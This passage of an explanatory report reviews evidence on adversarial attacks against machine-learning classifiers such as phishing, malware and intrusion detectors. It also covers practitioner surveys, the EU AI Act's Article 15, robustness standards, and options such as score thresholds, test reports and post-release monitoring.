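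A 2021 contest gave some indication of how skilled people attack a model they cannot inspect. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries, and the third-placed team needed 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winners submitted theirs last. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which would rank the winners' attack as easier even if it took them much more time.

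Apruzzese and colleagues found that published research rarely considers such costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of those 88 gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. They argue that attackers choose the working method that takes the least money and effort, so a defence can be worthwhile even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge.

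Carlini and colleagues took from cryptography the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. How strictly to apply it depends on the system. If a company can keep its model private, limit queries and change the defence quickly, stopping low-effort attacks may bring most of the benefit. If it releases the model's weights, anyone can compute gradients, so white-box robustness matters much more.

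### Later evidence on real attackers

Recent papers still repeat the claim that attackers do not use gradients, often without new data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect intruders from network traffic, states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it does not independently confirm their finding. The claim also supports the paper's own argument that expensive defences are unnecessary.

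The paper gives technical reasons to expect simpler attacks. An intruder usually cannot access the detector's gradients or query it freely. Measurements of network traffic also depend on one another, so changing one arbitrarily may produce traffic that could not exist. The paper describes blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model and no queries, as the most practical attack. A tester can try these with little compute before running PGD.

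*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests a malware detector in commercial use with an attack that uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change. It acknowledges that real attackers may instead use fuzzing, which means trying many random changes and keeping those that work. In this example, the two methods differ mainly in efficiency, since a random search needs more attempts to find the promising changes that a gradient identifies. A model that fails under a gradient-based attack may therefore also fail under a long random search, so gradient-based tests are useful even if criminals never compute a gradient. The study shows how researchers can attack a production system, but does not report that criminals have done so.

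### Unreported incidents and unknown exposure

An absence of recorded incidents is weak evidence of safety. The filter cannot distinguish a successful evasion from a correct decision, and a victim who reports the attack will describe a stolen password rather than an adversarial example. If 1,000 such attacks succeed, and for each there is a 0.1% chance that someone detects it, identifies its cause and reports it publicly, the chance that no report appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and concluded that they could not yet prove it either way.

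The number of failures also means little without the number of opportunities to fail. The pages that the phishing detector was uncertain about in July 2022 would be 1% of the total if it examined 900,000 pages, but 0.01% if it examined 90 million. For attacks, the relevant failure rate is the share of deliberate evasion attempts that succeed. Even the total number of pages would not be enough to calculate that rate, because nobody records all the attempts.

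Publication can bias the medical evidence in either direction. A widely used product that misses two thirds of cases attracts journals and reporters, while a model that works as expected may never appear in print. But developers have little reason to publish bad results for their own models, and Yu and colleagues list publication bias among the limitations of their review. The hospitals that publish are also unusual. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study had staff who could collect the data and check the model's predictions, and all four had adjusted the model beforehand. Their results may not show how well the model works at many of the other hospitals that use it.

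## What organisations test and what laws and standards require

The main surveys of AI security cover how worried people are about attacks and what protection they have, so they give little direct evidence of how many organisations test robustness before release. From December 2027, EU law will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, but it sets no minimum score.

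### Early surveys of practice

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a Microsoft study, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the person who built the models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine-learning systems. All 28 considered AI security important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. When asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations chose poisoning (tampering with training data) and only two chose adversarial examples.

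Most of these organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, and none was a startup, so the result may not apply to companies in general. The interviews also covered only deliberate attacks, so an organisation that did not secure its models against attackers might still have tested them on data from a new place.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Of these, 17.3% said they had seen someone get around an AI-based system or workflow, but only five people (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself. Three described altered inputs and two described poisoning. Two of the reports of altered inputs concerned image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. Most of the other descriptions concerned ordinary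 security problems, such as stolen data, or were too vague to classify.

The respondents probably knew more about the subject than most practitioners. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and several online communities, including one for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software package for attacking and defending models. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they knew too little, had no experience of the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field. Their answers would probably have lowered the average concern.

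Low concern may also be reasonable. Respondents who considered altered inputs irrelevant most often said that an attacker could not reach the data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) likewise suggests that practitioners may worry little because their companies give outsiders little access to the models. But restricting access does not protect a model from distribution shift, so it does not justify skipping tests on shifted data.

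### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) is the newest comparable survey. The researchers reviewed 74 studies and drew up 43 requirements for a robustness audit, which is a structured check of whether the evidence supports a claim of robustness. In July and August 2026, they asked practitioners to rate each requirement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They received valid responses from 128 people, and 81.2% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree".

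Respondents widely supported auditing in principle, but their ratings do not show what companies do. Every requirement described something desirable, such as checking data quality or documenting risks, and 71.9% of respondents supported even the least popular one. The ratings therefore give little guidance on what to do first when time and money are short.

Of the 128 people Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed, 57% had taken part in robustness testing, 42% in adversarial or non-adversarial evaluation and 23% in monitoring a model's robustness after release. These figures almost certainly overstate how common such work is, because the team found candidates partly by searching the software-sharing site GitHub for phrases such as "adversarial robustness". About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, so the sample does not represent expert auditors either.

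The low response rate adds more uncertainty. The team invited 1,720 people and received 143 responses, or 8.3%. Among the valid respondents, 73 had done robustness testing and 55 had not. The share among all those invited could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the remaining invitees had done any, to 97%, if all of them had, and the survey alone cannot narrow that range.

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals recruited at a cybersecurity conference and through a university's alumni network. Concern about attacks was associated with education in security (p = 0.017) but not significantly with education in machine learning (p = 0.101). With only 12 people and several such tests, the difference between these two results could easily be due to chance.

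Official statistics avoid much of the self-selection, but their questions are broader. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs an annual survey that, according to *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), aims to represent British businesses of every size. Fieldwork for DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) took place between August and December 2025. A summary, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, reports that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had cybersecurity measures for its risks. These measures include any kind of protection, so the share of businesses that had tested their own models by attacking them is probably much smaller.

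In a survey for the World Economic Forum, 64% of business leaders said their organisations assessed the security risks of their AI tools, according to SC Media's *Security risk assessments for AI tools nearly double*. The gap between 24% and 64% probably reflects differences in both who answered and what they were asked, since a company can assess a risk without protecting itself or testing a model.

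### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, covers only high-risk systems, which fall into two main groups. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. The second is AI for certain uses listed in an annex to the Act, in areas such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A classifier that screens patients for eye disease would probably be high-risk, but an ordinary spam filter would not.

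These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Once the duties apply, a provider that breaks them could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

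Article 15 separates three properties:

| Property | What the provider must do | Example of a relevant problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | reach an appropriate level, and declare the level and the measures used in the instructions | a screening model misses too many diseased eyes |
| Robustness | make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | a clinic's camera produces darker pictures than those in the training data |
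| Cybersecurity | protect the system from outsiders who try to change its use, output or performance | someone alters a picture so that the model misreads it |

The Act treats accuracy as one of several duties, so a high score on held-out data is not enough to satisfy Article 15. It lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity, whereas researchers call resistance to them adversarial robustness. A provider who tests only for faults and poor inputs would therefore miss part of Article 15.

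The Act does not specify how much robustness is "appropriate", which attacks a provider must test against or how far accuracy may fall. Another article requires the instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, but it sets no minimum levels.

### The standards and "Lost in Vagueness"

The EU relies on harmonised standards to supply the missing detail. Providers do not have to follow them, but authorities presume that a system that meets them also meets the legal requirements they cover. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the European standards bodies had published 15 AI standards and were working on 25 other projects. They had missed an April 2025 deadline and expected to finish in early 2026.

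Only one international document on robustness had by then become a European one. This was the first part of ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks. It describes three kinds of method:

- Statistical methods measure how far performance falls from its level on an unaltered reference set.
- Formal methods prove that a property holds, under restrictive assumptions.
- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

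The first part also lists measures of performance, such as accuracy and recall. A developer can use it to plan a test but cannot pass or fail it, because it is a technical report, which gives information and sets no requirements. The second part describes formal methods in more detail. A third part, still in preparation when Tamponi and colleagues wrote, is expected to cover methods for testing adversarial robustness and distribution shift.

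Tamponi and colleagues argue that such general documents leave providers to guess what they must prove. The existing report defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. To make a useful claim, a provider has to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

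Two published studies of medical image classifiers show how much robustness tests can differ. One looked for kidney cancer in tissue images and tested its network with six attacks, each at three strengths. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, training its network on images from China and testing it on images from the United States. Both used the same general type of network and compared the AUC before and after the change, whether an attack or a switch to US images, but the tests had almost nothing else in common.

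The example shows that different tests can suit different systems, but the researchers tested what interested them, so their choices do not show that either system needed only one kind of test. A cancer classifier may also be given images from an unfamiliar scanner, and someone with a reason to alter an X-ray may also get access to it.

To make the standards more specific, Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers. General standards would keep the shared terms and principles. Standards for each field would list the changes a system is likely to face, their causes and ways to reduce the damage. A public repository would link these risks to suitable tests and benchmarks, and providers could suggest new methods and describe their experience there. Standards bodies would maintain the repository and use the suggestions to update the standards more quickly. Providers could also try their systems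 in regulatory sandboxes, where national authorities supervise tests under realistic conditions.

The proposal fits the evidence that robustness to one change does not carry over to another. Its main risk is that providers could choose the easiest test on the list. A repository would reduce this risk if it listed each test's known weaknesses and required at least one test that suits the system's main threats. Tamponi and colleagues have not tried the proposal with providers, so it is unclear whether it would produce better tests or only more documentation.

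### NIST's taxonomy and a medical-device rule

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It also describes defences and their limits. Laboratories that use its terms can tell whether they tested the same threat. The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no passing score.

Rules for a single type of product can be more precise. In the United States, 21 CFR 886.1100 covers software that checks retinal photographs for eye disease. Manufacturers must evaluate the software under the conditions of clinical use and measure how its results vary between users and between cameras. They must also provide training in taking good photographs and test how that training affects users.

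These requirements would have been useful in the Thai clinics, where the eye-screening system rejected many of the nurses' photographs. They require evidence about how a system handles specific kinds of shift, and a random held-out sample cannot provide it. But the regulation does not require an attack test or set a minimum score, so the regulator still has to judge whether the results are good enough.

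### A fixed threshold

A regulator or buyer could require a minimum score, such as 50% robust accuracy under a named attack and budget. Anyone with access to the model could check the result, and a provider could not explain away a failure. A threshold also gives developers a clear target before they begin.

A robustness target is only as reliable as the attack used to test it. The published score of k-winners-take-all would have met a 50% target, but stronger attacks later brought it below 20%. An evolutionary search that used the official test as its fitness function could also select networks that do well on that test but fail under stronger attacks, as the NERO-Net search did with FGSM.

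A model slightly below the threshold can pass by chance. One with a true robust accuracy of 48% has about a 10% chance of scoring at least 50% on 1,000 random images. If the provider can test it five times, with new images each time, and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 42%. A regulator could make this less likely by limiting the number of attempts or by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 50%.

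Because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, a single threshold for all uses might also force providers to needlessly accept more everyday errors in systems that are unlikely to face an attacker. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore recommend common rules for the evidence behind a claim instead of one test or threshold for every system.

Fixed thresholds make the most sense for narrow tasks with agreed tests and known consequences of failure.

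### A required test report

Regulators can instead require that a test be run and published, without requiring a particular score. This works for many kinds of system and lets a buyer set a stricter limit than the regulator would. A hospital, for example, can compare the reported test conditions with its own cameras and patients. Jiang and colleagues suggest using evidence of adversarial robustness in procurement and certification, and testing high-risk systems with adaptive attacks before release.

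A report can mislead if no rules govern its content. For example, if a summary omitted the attack and the budget, Geraeinejad and colleagues' 56.56% accuracy under a very weak PGD attack would look better than the 44.04% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under AutoAttack.

A useful report would therefore need to state at least:

- the version of the system and the source of the test data;
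- the threat model, with the budget measured on the original input;
- the attacks and shifts tried, including the number of steps and restarts;
- accuracy before and after each change, as a share of all inputs;
- how many inputs the system rejected;
- what the testers could not examine.

The last item matters when a product depends on another company's model. Two respondents raised this problem with Owotogbe and colleagues, who added a 44th requirement after the survey. An auditor should identify such components and state how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion.

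Requiring providers to report robustness reduces clean accuracy less than requiring a minimum level of it, because a reporting rule does not force anyone to retrain a model. That is also its main weakness, since a provider can publish a terrible result and still sell the system. The rule works only if buyers or regulators read the report and are willing to reject a product. For most systems, a report with fixed contents still seems the best place to start, because setting a sensible minimum requires comparable results, which few fields have yet.

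### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can cover only the changes that someone thought of. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that developers do most of their testing before deployment and that related studies list the possible faults and shifts in advance. Monitoring uses the inputs the deployed system receives and can reveal changes that nobody listed. It also suits models that change after release, since an old test result may not apply to a new version.

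The drawback is that people may suffer harm before anyone notices a fault. Suppose a clinic has an expert check 50 random cases a month and investigates when the model gets seven or more wrong. At 95% accuracy, this rule causes a false alarm in about 1% of months. If accuracy falls to 85%, the clinic has a 64% chance of noticing within a month and an 87% chance within two. Checking more cases would reveal the decline sooner but take more of the expert's time.

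Monitoring is much weaker against attackers because successful evasions usually go unrecorded. A company can still watch for repeated queries and attack its own system regularly. Jiang and colleagues recommend tracking attack success rates and having procedures for incidents and repairs.

A duty to monitor a system must also specify when to reassess it and what to do if it fails. Owotogbe and colleagues advise a new assessment after changes that could affect the robustness claim, rather than after every small update. If the system fails, the operator might stop a release, pause the system or return to an earlier version. Someone must have the authority to take those steps.
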